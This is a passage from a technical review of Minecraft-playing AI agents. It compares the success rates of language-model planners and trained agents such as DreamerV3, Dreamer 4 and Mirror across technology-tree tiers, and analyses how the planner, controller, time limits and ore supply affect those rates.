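| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 60% | 17% | 36% | 19% | 29% | 55% |

Switching from GLM-4.7 to GPT-5.5 raises success by about 10 percentage points at iron and 8 at diamond, which are relative gains of a fifth and nearly three quarters. The other four agents also gain proportionally more at diamond than at iron. A planner that makes fewer mistakes per decision would produce this pattern.

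Smaller gaps between models may be noise. *MineEvolve* doesn't give the number of episodes per task. If there were 30, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain at diamond would run from about 1 to 15 points, and the 2-point difference between Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash would be too small to distinguish from chance.

The rest of the agent affects success more than the language model does. With GPT-5.5 as planner, DEPS succeeds at 20% of iron tasks and MineEvolve at 60%. MineEvolve with GLM-4.7, the weakest of the five models, succeeds at slightly more iron tasks than Optimus-1 with GPT-5.5.

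The Optimus-1 results span a longer period. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the agent's success rate with GPT-4V at 92% for stone, 47% for iron and 12% for diamond. The rerun with GPT-5.5 gave 95%, 49% and 15%. The two task lists differ, so these small gains are uncertain, but switching to a much better language model clearly didn't produce a large improvement.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested language models on a group of Minecraft iron tasks (tools, buckets and shears). When each model wrote a single plan that it could not revise, GPT-4 succeeded at 4.9% of the tasks and three weaker models at 0.5% or less. Revising plans and choosing the nearest sub-goal helped far more than switching to GPT-4. With both changes, Codex, OpenAI's programming model, rose from 0.5% to 13.8% on the same tasks, and GPT-4 reached 16.2%.

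With an oracle controller, which carries out sub-goals correctly, DEPS obtained a diamond in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.6% with the learned controller. In MC-TextWorld, where no controller is needed, it succeeded 50% of the time. So the planner often failed too, but if planning and control fail independently, a perfect planner would have raised the 0.6% to only about 1%.

In newer tests, a better controller has helped at iron, where Optimus-2 beats Optimus-1 by 6 to 8 points with every language model. At diamond, its results range from 4 points better to slightly worse. But MineEvolve uses STEVE-1 and still does slightly better than Optimus-2 at iron with all five models, so STEVE-1 doesn't set a fixed limit on success. MineEvolve's notes seem to be part of the reason. In a separate test on tasks it hadn't practised, 400 episodes of experience raised its success from 40% to 53% at iron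 and from 9% to 16% at diamond.

Those notes change the plan, so the improvement counts as better planning, but it doesn't depend on knowing more of the technology tree. A planner that already knows every recipe can still improve by learning how its controller gets stuck, for example by learning to clear the dirt in front of a tree.

### Testing the constant-probability model

The tier success rates that Li and colleagues published for Optimus-1 provide a check on the formula p^n. The table uses the depth of each tier's pickaxe as a rough depth for the whole tier. It lists the formula's predictions twice, first with p estimated from the stone rate (98.9% per sub-goal) and then from the iron rate (93.3%).

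| Tier | Depth | Optimus-1 | Predicted from stone | Predicted from iron | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 5 | 99% | 94% | 71% | 100% |
| Stone | 7 | 92% | 92% | 62% | 100% |
| Iron | 11 | 47% | 88% | 47% | 86% |
| Diamond | 13 | 12% | 86% | 41% | 17% |

Neither value of p comes close to fitting all four tiers. An agent that kept its stone-tier reliability would succeed at 86% of diamond tasks, but Optimus-1 succeeds at 12%. Using Li and colleagues' larger sub-goal counts doesn't improve the fit, since the prediction is then 87%. Success drops sharply between stone and iron, and again between iron and diamond, even though the diamond tasks allow three times as many steps as the iron ones.

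In results for single items, nearly the whole drop at iron occurs at one sub-goal, finding and mining the ore. Optimus-1 obtains cobblestone in 95% of attempts, a furnace in 94% and a stone pickaxe in 97%, but iron ore in only 50%. It obtains an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe in 59% each, so smelting and crafting cause few further failures. The ingot can't be easier to get than the ore it comes from, so its higher rate must come from chance or from different time limits.

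The DEPS controller had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested its skills separately and found that, within 3,000 steps, it mined cobblestone in 95% of attempts but collected three iron ore in only 16%. It smelted in 80% of attempts and crafted at a table in 90%. Multiplying the rates for iron ore, smelting and crafting gives 12%, close to the 10% of attempts in which DEPS made an iron pickaxe. The estimate is crude because it ignores retries, which would raise it, and earlier sub-goals, which would lower it. Still, control failures alone could account for most of this agent's trouble at the iron tier.

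People also do much worse at diamond. Li and colleagues hired ten volunteers, each with at least 20 hours of experience in the game, to attempt every task ten times under the same conditions as the agent. Their success rate fell from 86% at iron to 17% at diamond, a factor of five, while Optimus-1's fell by a factor of four. Some volunteers may not have known every recipe, but the more likely obstacle is finding diamonds within 30 minutes, even with the raised ore supply. The agent has a problem of its own at iron, where its success rate fell 46 percentage points from stone, compared with 14 for the volunteers.

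The gold and redstone results are further evidence against a constant chance of success per sub-goal. Items in both groups have a depth of 13 or 14, yet Optimus-1 succeeds at 25% of redstone tasks and 9% of gold ones. The human players also succeed more often at redstone tasks (33%) than gold ones (17%), as do all 25 combinations of agent and language model in *MineEvolve*.

The most likely reason agents succeed less often with gold than with redstone is that gold ore is harder to find. Gold ore also needs smelting, but an agent at this stage has already smelted iron, so the extra step should be easy. Differences in quantity don't fully explain the gap either, since Optimus-1 obtained a single gold ingot in 16% of attempts but made a redstone torch, which takes one piece of redstone, in 30%.

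### StructAgent

Wu and colleagues' results look quite different. They built StructAgent mainly for office software and websites, and used Minecraft to test whether the design would work elsewhere. The agent counts a sub-goal as done only after confirming it in the inventory, and takes its plans from a graph of 613 items. The planner model was GPT-4o, and the highest tier tested was redstone.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Gold | Redstone |
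|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructAgent | 100% | 70% | 65% | 86% | 57% |
| Optimus-1, as published in 2024 | 99% | 92% | 47% | 9% | 25% |

StructAgent's success rate does not drop sharply at iron, and it is higher at gold than at stone. The gold result would be remarkable if confirmed, since every golden tool requires an iron pickaxe, but the rates match exactly what a single attempt at each task would give: 12 of 12 at wood, 7 of 10 at stone, 11 of 17 at iron, 6 of 7 at gold and 4 of 7 at redstone. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to nearly 100% for gold and from 38% to 86% for iron. Gold is the only tier where StructAgent clearly differs from Optimus-1.

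Starting materials may also have helped. Wu and colleagues list one failure in which the agent started with ten cobblestone but the plan required eleven, so at least some attempts seem not to have begun with an empty inventory.

An earlier version of the agent searched its memory of past successes before it looked at the recipe graph. The memory held seven successes from the stone tier and none from iron, so every request for an iron item retrieved a stone-tier plan. GPT-4o followed the example and wrote plans that stopped at wooden or stone items. The agent failed all 17 iron tasks, but completed 11 of them when the recipe graph took priority.

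In that version, the sharp drop in success at iron was entirely a planning failure. A misleading example caused it rather than the length of the chain, and correcting the example removed most of the drop.

Most of the remaining failures at iron and above involved control. StructAgent crafts with a helper program that calculates where to move the cursor but doesn't look at the screen, so small errors add up and the cursor misses the slots. In many failed attempts, the agent completed every earlier sub-goal, then spent the rest of its time on the last recipe, sometimes retrying more than 100 times.

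### Why the tables are hard to compare

Comparisons within *MineEvolve* are the safest, because all the agents there had the same tasks and time limits. Across papers, almost every part of the test changes:

| | DEPS | Optimus-1 | StructAgent | MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit, iron tools | 6,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 to 18,000 | Not given |
| Step limit, diamond | 12,000 | 36,000 | Not tested | Not given |
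| Starting items | An axe | None | Apparently some | None |
| Crafting | Single command | Single command | Helper that moves the cursor | Built-in action |
| Episodes per task | At least 30 | 26 to 95 | Apparently 1 | Not given |

Time limits alone can create a large gap in success rates. On the tasks DEPS had used, Li and colleagues report success rates for an iron pickaxe of 59% for Optimus-1 and 10% for DEPS. But Optimus-1 was allowed twice as many steps. Its successful attempts averaged slightly more than DEPS's limit of 6,000 steps, so many of them would have failed under that limit. For a diamond, the rates were 9% and 0.6%, and Optimus-1's successful attempts averaged far more than DEPS's limit of 12,000 steps. In the diamond comparison, one system also played in worlds with extra ore while the other played in ordinary ones.

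A different environment or controller can change the results as much as a different planner. Wang and colleagues tested the same planning method, DEPS, in MineDojo with a controller they had trained and in MineRL with STEVE-1 as the controller. Success on hunting and food tasks was 62% in MineDojo and 24% in MineRL, while success on diamonds was 0.6% in MineDojo and 1.8% in MineRL.

Changing the setting can even reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues also compare Optimus-1 with MP5, an agent that acts through code in MineDojo. MP5 made a wooden pickaxe less often than Optimus-1 (80% against 100%) but mined a diamond more often (30% against 9%).

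Some papers also copy an older agent's results instead of rerunning it. The Optimus-1 row in the StructAgent comparison comes from the 2024 paper, so it reflects a different planner model, task list, time limit and way of crafting. The comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in results.

Finally, the rates for single items are imprecise. Optimus-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 11 of 70 attempts, or 15.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 26%:

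- At a true rate of 8%, an agent would get 11 or more successes in 70 attempts only about 2.5% of the time.
- At a true rate of 26%, it would get 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

This uncertainty explains some odd results. Optimus-1 appears to make diamond pickaxes more often than it mines a single diamond (9%), although each pickaxe requires three diamonds. Its success rate for a diamond axe is only 4%, even though the axe and the pickaxe require the same materials.

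Optimus-1 made an iron chestplate in 17 of 36 attempts but iron leggings in only 2 of 30, even though the two have the same depth and time limit and the chestplate takes one more ingot. The gap is too large to be explained by chance alone, and it probably reflects a problem specific to leggings, such as a faulty plan. That problem doesn't show in the average for the armor group.

Group averages are more precise because they pool several items. Optimus-1's seven diamond tasks total about 51 successes in 448 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 9% to just under 15%. That is enough to show that it outperforms DEPS, which scored 0.6% in the same table. Li and colleagues also report a 29% improvement over JARVIS-1 at diamond, from 9.0% to 11.6%. The JARVIS-1 rate lies inside Optimus-1's interval, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

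## Agents trained to play: how many reach each milestone

The best agent with a language-model planner, MineEvolve with GPT-5.5, succeeds at 60% of iron tasks. Four years earlier, OpenAI trained an agent with no separate planner that made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its episodes and found a diamond in almost 20%. It had only ten minutes per episode and used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. The comparison doesn't fairly test the two designs, because OpenAI's agent trained for the equivalent of 22 years on a single goal, while the language-model agents attempt dozens. But it does show that agents can do much better at the iron tier than those with language-model planners do now.

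Researchers train agents like OpenAI's on recordings of human play, on rewards, or on both. They often publish the share of episodes that reached each milestone on the way to a diamond, so readers can see where episodes stop.

### The MineRL competitions

Much of this work began with a 2019 contest in which teams had to train an agent to obtain a diamond. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* reports that the organisers gave teams over 60 million recorded pairs of a game situation and the action a person took in it. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually needed enormous amounts of practice. The rules limited practice so that teams would have to make good use of the human recordings.

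A team's average score doesn't show how often its agent reached each milestone, because the reward for an item roughly doubled from one milestone to the next. If rewards start at 1 point and double exactly, each one is slightly larger than all the earlier ones combined, so a few episodes that reach late milestones can dominate the average. An agent that earns the first eight rewards (255 points) in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others averages 25.5 points, while an agent that earns the first four rewards every time averages 15.

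No team obtained a diamond in 2019, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The organisers kept the same task for the next contest. In *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), they named rare rewards and the long horizon as its two main challenges. By 2022, Baker and colleagues knew of two agents that had found diamonds. Both used simplified controls, and each found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes.

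### Video PreTraining

Baker and colleagues trained OpenAI's agent in four stages:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement. From about 2,000 hours of this, they trained a network to work out which action a player had taken from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
2. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of web videos with the players' probable actions, then trained a second network to imitate those players.
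3. They trained the second network further on videos of people starting in a new world.
4. They let it play about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

Imitation alone didn't take the agent far. After the second stage it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and got no further up the tree. The third stage multiplied the number of crafting tables by 2.5 but added no new items. Most of the progress came from the rewards, though only because of the earlier stages, as a comparison of different starting points shows:

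| Starting point for reward training | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | Hardly any reward; never collected logs reliably |
| After web videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| After web and new-world videos | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, without protection against forgetting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The protection in the last row is a penalty for drifting too far from the behaviour learned from videos. Without it, the agent probably loses skills before it can use them. Practice at chopping trees changes the network, and what it had learned about making pickaxes fades because that skill isn't yet earning any reward. An agent can therefore get stuck early in the technology tree because of how it was trained, even if it once had some of the skills for later steps.

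The finished agent did better than people at the first two of these milestones and much worse at the third. The lower half of the table gives conditional success from one item to the next.

| | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, all episodes | Over 80% | Almost 20% | 2.5% |
| Human players, all episodes | 57% | 15% | 12% |
| Agent, conditional | | About 25% | About 13% |
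| Human players, conditional | | 26% | 80% |

Once they had an iron pickaxe, the agent and the human players found a diamond about equally often. But four in five of the players who found one went on to make the diamond pickaxe, while the agent did so only about one time in eight. The pickaxe needs three diamonds, so an agent that has mined one may still need two more. The agent may have run out of time, or reached this stage too rarely to learn it well. The players may also have had longer, since *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the players' time limit as 20 minutes.

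A constant chance of success per sub-goal doesn't fit this agent any better than it fits the language-model agents. An 80% success rate over the eleven sub-goals of an iron pickaxe implies 98% for each, and at that rate the agent would find a diamond in 78% of its episodes.

### DreamerV3: diamonds without human examples

OpenAI's agent had to learn from tens of thousands of hours of human play before it could learn much from rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds from scratch, using only rewards. *Nature* published a later version as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025).

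DreamerV3 consists of three networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen after an action, including any reward. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The actor chooses the actions. As the agent plays, the world model learns from what happens, and the actor trains on sequences that the world model predicts. Each sequence lasts 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of game time, and the critic estimates the reward that would come after that. In the real game, the actor chooses each action from the current situation, without first testing alternatives in the world model.

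The agent earns one point the first time in an episode that it reaches each of twelve milestones, from the first log to a diamond. It also loses a hundredth of a point for each heart of health lost and regains it when the heart comes back. It receives a small image of the screen, its inventory as numbers, and the largest amount of each item it has held so far in the episode, so its input always shows which milestones it has reached.

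Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control:

- Crafting takes a single command, with no menus or cursor.
- Blocks break faster, so that a beginner can break one by chance.
- The jump key stays down for a fifth of a second, because a shorter press often has no effect.
- Breaking diamond ore no longer ends the episode. In the original environment, many episodes ended before the agent could pick up the diamond it had just mined.

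The best-known result is that all ten training runs found diamonds, but at the end of training the agents obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes. The two figures are compatible because each run had at least 2,777 episodes (100 million training steps, with at most 36,000 per episode). Over that many episodes, even an agent with a 0.1% chance of finding a diamond in each would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The method therefore reliably discovers diamonds during training, but the trained agent cannot reliably fetch one.

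Scientific American (2025) reported that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. A full training run also took nine days on one graphics processor, but it contained about 58 days of play because 64 copies of the game ran at once.

The other learning methods in the same test never found a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, so it typically stopped around the ninth of the twelve milestones. The next best method, IMPALA, averaged 7.1, and PPO, a standard method, averaged 5.1.

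### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that had no live practice in the game and learned only from about 2,500 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had paid for. It first learned to predict the next video frame from the player's actions, which produced a rough simulation of Minecraft that a person can play. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside the simulation, with rewards for completing tasks.

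The researchers then tested it in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, with full native control. In each one, they gave the agent a fixed list of 25 tasks in order, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The agent can look back over only the last 9.6 seconds, so it depends on this list to keep track of its progress. The list has no entry for placing the furnace or getting fuel, so the agent has to do both without being prompted.

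Hafner and colleagues also tested versions of the agent that had learned only by imitation, with and without the list:

| Milestone | Imitation, no list | Imitation with list | Dreamer 4 | Average time, Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.9 min |
| Planks | 91.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 2.0 min |
| Stick | 90.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 2.9 min |
| Crafting table | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 4.4 min |
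| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 5.0 min |
| Cobblestone | 77.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 5.6 min |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 6.7 min |
| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 9.9 min |
| Furnace | 28.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% | 11.0 min |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 12.4 min |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 13.3 min |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 20.7 min |

The times are averages over the episodes that reached each milestone.

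The list raised the success rate for an iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, and much of the gain came at smelting. With the list, 44% of the episodes that produced iron ore also produced an ingot, compared with about 5% without it. The agent without a list may have been bad at choosing the next step, or it may have had no particular goal, because it had learned from people who were often doing something other than looking for diamonds.

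Dreamer 4's success rate fell from 97% for a wooden pickaxe to 0.7% for a diamond, even though the agent had a list of what to get and in what order. Choosing the wrong sub-goal therefore can't explain most of the drop.

The agent seems to have either found a diamond fairly soon after making an iron pickaxe or lost the ability to get one, so a lack of time doesn't explain why so few episodes reached a diamond. Episodes that produced an iron pickaxe did so after 13 minutes on average, which left about 47 minutes to look for a diamond. If the agent had been equally likely to find one in any of those minutes, the successes would have come about 37 minutes into the episode on average. The actual average was 20.7 minutes. There were only seven successes, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

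Two likely causes are death and a broken pickaxe. An iron pickaxe breaks after about 250 blocks, which an agent digging steadily can mine in several minutes. The list ends with mining diamonds, so it has no later step for making another pickaxe.

### Mirror: a video model shows the next move

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues reported that their agent, Mirror, obtained diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Mirror has two networks. The first uses recent frames to generate a short video, normally 1.6 seconds long, of what should happen next. The second outputs the key presses and mouse movements that would make the real game match that video. After the agent acts, the first network generates a new video from where the agent now is, so the agent can correct its mistakes.

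A short hand-written program chooses which item to get, not the first network, which Ryu and colleagues call a video planner. The program reads the inventory, works backwards from the diamond through the recipes to find the first item still missing, and passes the video network a caption such as "stone pickaxe". The researchers had to make the network follow these captions strictly because otherwise, after repeated failures, it often moved on to the next item too early.

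Mirror succeeded in 7 of 128 episodes and Dreamer 4 in 7 of 1,000. The improvement is too large to be chance, but with so few successes the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 11% for Mirror and 0.3% to 1.4% for Dreamer 4. Ryu and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning from video, which supplies knowledge of the game and the order of steps without any record of the players' actions. Mirror also started from a much larger network that NVIDIA had already trained on general video.

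The hand-written program may also account for some of the gain. If Mirror dies or breaks its pickaxe, the program detects the missing item and sends the agent back to replace it. Dreamer 4's published list has no such check. Running Dreamer 4 with Mirror's program could show how much this matters.

In a second version of Mirror, the action network learned without human key presses or rewards. It began by acting almost at random while trying to follow the generated videos, and learned from the effects of its own actions. At first it reached most milestones by luck. For example, the video network would keep showing a block breaking until the agent happened to hold the right button, and the action network would learn from that success. After 140 hours of play, 72.7% of this version's episodes produced a stone pickaxe and 15.6% an iron one, but none produced a diamond.

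To test whether the video network was holding Mirror back, Ryu and colleagues replaced the generated videos with an oracle, OpenAI's reward-trained agent playing in a copy of the game. Mirror saw the agent's frames but not its key presses, and learned to mine diamonds after about 80 hours of play. Its learning method was therefore good enough, and the generated videos were the limitation. The researchers had only 9.5 hours of footage of people going after diamonds, compared with 153 hours of people mining cobblestone. Any agent that learns from recordings faces this shortage, because most human players also stop before the diamond.

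Ryu and colleagues also mention Pan-4B, which Pantograph released in July 2026. It learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and can take different goals as input, but it still needed about 2,000 hours of recorded human actions.

### The hardest transitions

Conditional success shows how hard each step in the chain is. The table compares Dreamer 4 with the self-taught version of Mirror and with DreamerV3 after a tenth of its training, using rates that Ryu and colleagues read from a published graph.

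| From | To | Sub-goals added | Dreamer 4 | DreamerV3, early in training | Mirror, self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Wooden pickaxe | 5 | 97% | 77% | 95% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Cobblestone | 1 | 99% | 88% | 60% |
| Cobblestone | Stone pickaxe | 1 | 94% | 59% | 93% |
| Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | 1 | 74% | 32% | 43% |
| Iron ore | Iron ingot | 2 | 59% | 55% | 83% |
| Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | 1 | 73% | 24% | 46% |
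| Iron pickaxe | Diamond | 1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The columns can't be read as a ranking, because the agents played under different conditions. Dreamer 4 had an hour per episode and could continue after dying, while the other two had 30 minutes and one life. DreamerV3 had the easier controls.

Getting a diamond is by far the hardest step for Dreamer 4. It made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and went on to get a diamond in seven of them. OpenAI's agent managed this step about ten times as often, in a sixth of the time. OpenAI's agent had practised in the real game, whereas Dreamer 4 had practised only in a simulation that is often wrong about the inventory and has a memory of a few seconds.

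The zero diamond counts for the other two agents are weaker evidence, because so few of their episodes produced the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. Even with an hour and more than one life, Mirror made one in only 20 episodes. Its true chance of then finding a diamond could be as high as 17%.

Before the diamond, all three agents fail in many episodes between the stone pickaxe and the first iron ore, as the language-model agents do. They also fail in many between the first ingot and the iron pickaxe. An agent can reach the ingot milestone by finding and smelting one piece of ore, but the pickaxe needs three ingots, so it may still have to find two more pieces.

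Mirror also often failed at cobblestone, which it obtained in only 73 of the 121 episodes that produced a wooden pickaxe. The stricter rules are partly responsible. Death ended 48 of its 128 episodes early, and when episodes lasted an hour and allowed more lives, its rate for a stone pickaxe rose from 53% to 73%. Since the hand-written program keeps setting the right item as the goal, most of these early losses must come from control, danger or lack of time.

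### Planning or a learned route

All these agents had outside help with the order of steps. Dreamer 4 received a list of them, Mirror had a program containing the recipes, and DreamerV3 and OpenAI's agent received a reward for each item along the way. Their results therefore can't show whether an agent could work out the technology tree by itself. DreamerV3 and OpenAI's agent still have to decide what to do next during play, and there are two possible explanations of how they do it.

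One is that they have learned a route. Every episode has the same goal and starts with an empty inventory, and the game allows only a few orders. An agent can then get by with simple habits, such as making planks whenever it has logs, and never compare one sequence of steps with another. DreamerV3's design fits this description. It doesn't look ahead during play, and its training gives very little weight to distant rewards:

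weight of a reward t steps away = 0.997^t

The weight on a future reward halves with every 11.5 seconds of delay and falls below 3% after one minute. When the agent chops its first tree, a diamond 20 minutes away has practically no influence on it. It chops the tree because of the rewards for the log and the next few items. If the diamond were the only reward, the agent would have almost nothing to guide its first steps.

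On the other view, these agents do plan, at least over short stretches. DreamerV3 earns a point for its first piece of iron ore and nothing for the second or third, but it needs all three to make an iron pickaxe. When it keeps mining, it gives up time now for a later reward. Its critic makes this possible by learning which situations tend to lead to rewards, so much of the looking ahead happens during training. The agents also can't be repeating a fixed series of key presses, since every world is different. Baker and colleagues saw their agent explore caves and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier.

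Both views predict the same milestone rates, because the habitual order is also a correct one. An experiment could distinguish them by starting the agent with an iron pickaxe. If the agent chooses actions according to what it still needs, it should start digging for diamonds at once, but if it depends on a learned route, it may chop down a tree. Changing a recipe would be a harder test, because an agent following its old habits would then collect the wrong materials.

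## Experiments that change one part at a time

Milestone rates show where episodes end but not why. Researchers can look for the cause by changing one part of the test, such as the planner, the controller or the supply of ore, and keeping everything else the same. Lee and colleagues did this most thoroughly with their agent XENON, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026. In the ordinary game, XENON's controller couldn't gather the materials for diamond items, so it never made one, and a perfect planner did no better. When ore was plentiful, success depended mostly on the planner, and XENON completed three quarters of the diamond tasks.

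### How XENON learns

XENON starts with a rough dependency graph and corrects it by playing. Its planner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, first guesses what each item requires. It named the right ingredients for only 23% of 75 items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for only 8%. Lee and colleagues also supply three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond.

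When XENON first obtains an item, it replaces its guess at the item's requirements with what it actually used. If it keeps failing to get an item, it uses the requirements of similarly named items it has already obtained, and increases the quantities with each revision.

XENON also counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed for each item. Once an action's failures outnumber its successes by two, XENON stops offering that action to the language model. If all three actions reach this margin, XENON treats the graph as wrong and revises the item's requirements.

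For some tests, Lee and colleagues replaced the learned graph with the game's correct graph, called an oracle. This leaves the choice of action for each item as XENON's main possible source of error.

### Taking away the extra ore

The 67-goal suite places extra ore near the agent as it digs. Lee and colleagues also ran their tests in the ordinary game. There they added an oracle planner that produces a correct plan for every goal. The table also includes their reruns of DEPS and Optimus-1 with the same 7-billion-parameter model. Every agent except DEPS had the correct graph.

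| Agent | Iron, extra ore | Iron, ordinary game | Diamond, extra ore | Diamond, ordinary game | Gold, extra ore | Gold, ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Optimus-1 | 23% | 13% | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| XENON | 83% | 24% | 75% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Oracle planner | Not tested | 27% | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 0% |

The oracle planner never leaves out the furnace or lists too little iron. Crafting and smelting can't fail either, since both are instant commands in this setup. So the agent must have run out of time, got stuck or died while gathering raw materials.

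Most of the iron failures probably happened because the agent didn't get iron ore. With extra ore, XENON succeeds at 93% of stone tasks, and the extra ore doesn't make wood or cobblestone easier to find. The agent should therefore reach a stone pickaxe in roughly nine out of ten episodes of the ordinary game too, yet only about one in four ends with an iron item.

XENON's 24% success rate at iron is close to the oracle planner's 27%, and the difference could be due to chance. Better planning could therefore have raised XENON's success at iron only slightly, if at all, in the ordinary game, and couldn't have raised it noticeably at diamond or gold.

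The diamond tier is possible in the ordinary game, despite the zeros. OpenAI's reward-trained agent found a diamond in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes without extra ore. XENON's true success rate could still be about 1% if Lee and colleagues made as many attempts in the ordinary game as they did with extra ore (277 for the diamond tier). The main obstacle is XENON's controller, STEVE-1, which is bad at searching.

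### Replacing the planner

When ore is plentiful, the planner makes an enormous difference. Optimus-1 and XENON had the same language model, controller, graph and world, but XENON's success rate was 60 percentage points higher at iron and 65 points higher at diamond. (Lee and colleagues give Optimus-1's iron rate as 22% in one table and 23% in another.)

Optimus-1 asks the language model for the whole plan at once, while XENON asks for one action at a time. Lee and colleagues counted two kinds of planning error in the failed attempts:

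| Error in the plan | Optimus-1, share of failed attempts | XENON, share of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required sub-goal | 44% | 0% |
| Chose an invalid action, such as mining an item that has to be crafted | 37% | 2% |

A plan can contain both errors, so between 44% and 81% of Optimus-1's failed attempts had at least one of them. If few plans had both, these errors are common enough to explain most of the gap with XENON. Correcting 81% of the failures at iron would raise Optimus-1's success from 23% to about 85%, close to XENON's 83%.

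The model left items out of a long plan even though its prompt listed them, so these mistakes didn't come from a lack of information about the technology tree.

The comparison changes more than one part, because the agents also differ in how they rescue a stuck controller. Both can interrupt it with a temporary instruction, such as "get out of the water". Optimus-1 checks at fixed intervals whether to interrupt, while XENON checks only when the controller is making no progress. In a separate test, adding this feature to XENON raised success by at most 7 percentage points in any tier, so it can explain only a small part of the difference in success.

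A better planner helps more when the world has extra ore. Switching from Optimus-1 to XENON raises success on iron tasks by 60 points with extra ore, but by 11 in the ordinary game. On diamond tasks, it raises success by 65 points with extra ore and not at all in the ordinary game. Tests in the ordinary game alone would suggest that planning hardly matters for diamond tasks and would miss the many errors in Optimus-1's plans, because an agent that can't gather diamonds fails whether its diamond plan is right or wrong.

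Lee and colleagues also compare XENON with Optimus-1's published results, but this is less reliable than the rerun. In the original Optimus-1 study, even the human players, who also had extra ore, succeeded at only 17% of diamond tasks. XENON may therefore have reached 75% because the published program supplies more ore than those players had. The program may also favor an agent that keeps digging down over a person who explores caves.

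### A smoother decline

XENON's rates with extra ore fall much more gradually than Optimus-1's, so they are a fairer test of the formula p^n. As before, n in the table is the depth of each tier's pickaxe, or 13 for redstone. The two estimates of p come from XENON's stone rate (99.0% per sub-goal) and its iron rate (98.3%).

| Tier | Depth | XENON | Predicted from stone | Predicted from iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
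| Wood | 5 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Stone | 7 | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| Iron | 11 | 83% | 89% | 83% |
| Diamond | 13 | 75% | 87% | 80% |
| Redstone | 13 | 75% | 87% | 80% |
| Gold | 14 | 73% | 86% | 79% |

The predictions from the iron rate are never off by more than 6 percentage points. The prediction from stone is 12 points too high at diamond here, compared with 74 points for Optimus-1 in 2024. Most of the sudden drops disappear when the graph is correct, planning errors are few and ore is plentiful.

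But the close fit is partly a coincidence. The sub-goals aren't equally likely to fail, because crafting can't fail when the agent has the materials. Sticks have depth 3 and wooden swords have depth 5, yet XENON obtains each in 95% of attempts.

The time limits also affect the shape of the curve, because diamond tasks get three times as many steps as iron ones. Five items in the armor group, a shield and four pieces of iron armor, have the same depth as an iron pickaxe but get the longer limit. XENON made them in 201 of 213 attempts (94%), although most of them need more iron than any tool does. With the longer limit, the iron tier would probably be near 94% too, so success would stay almost level from wood to iron and drop at diamond.

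The time limit alone can't explain the drop in Optimus-1's results at iron, since XENON had the same limit. Optimus-1's trouble with iron leggings was probably due to a faulty plan, because XENON made them in 39 of 40 attempts with the same controller.

### More diamonds at the same depth

The diamond items allow a comparison of different quantities at almost the same depth. Every item below has depth 13 except the diamond itself, which has depth 12, and all have the same time limit. The table sums XENON's results with the correct graph and extra ore.

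| Diamonds needed | Items | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diamond, shovel, jukebox | 90 of 124 | 73% |
| 2 | Sword, hoe | 58 of 70 | 83% |
| 3 | Axe, pickaxe | 59 of 83 | 71% |
| 4 or 5 | Boots, helmet | 59 of 90 | 66% |
| 7 or 8 | Leggings, chestplate | 23 of 89 | 26% |

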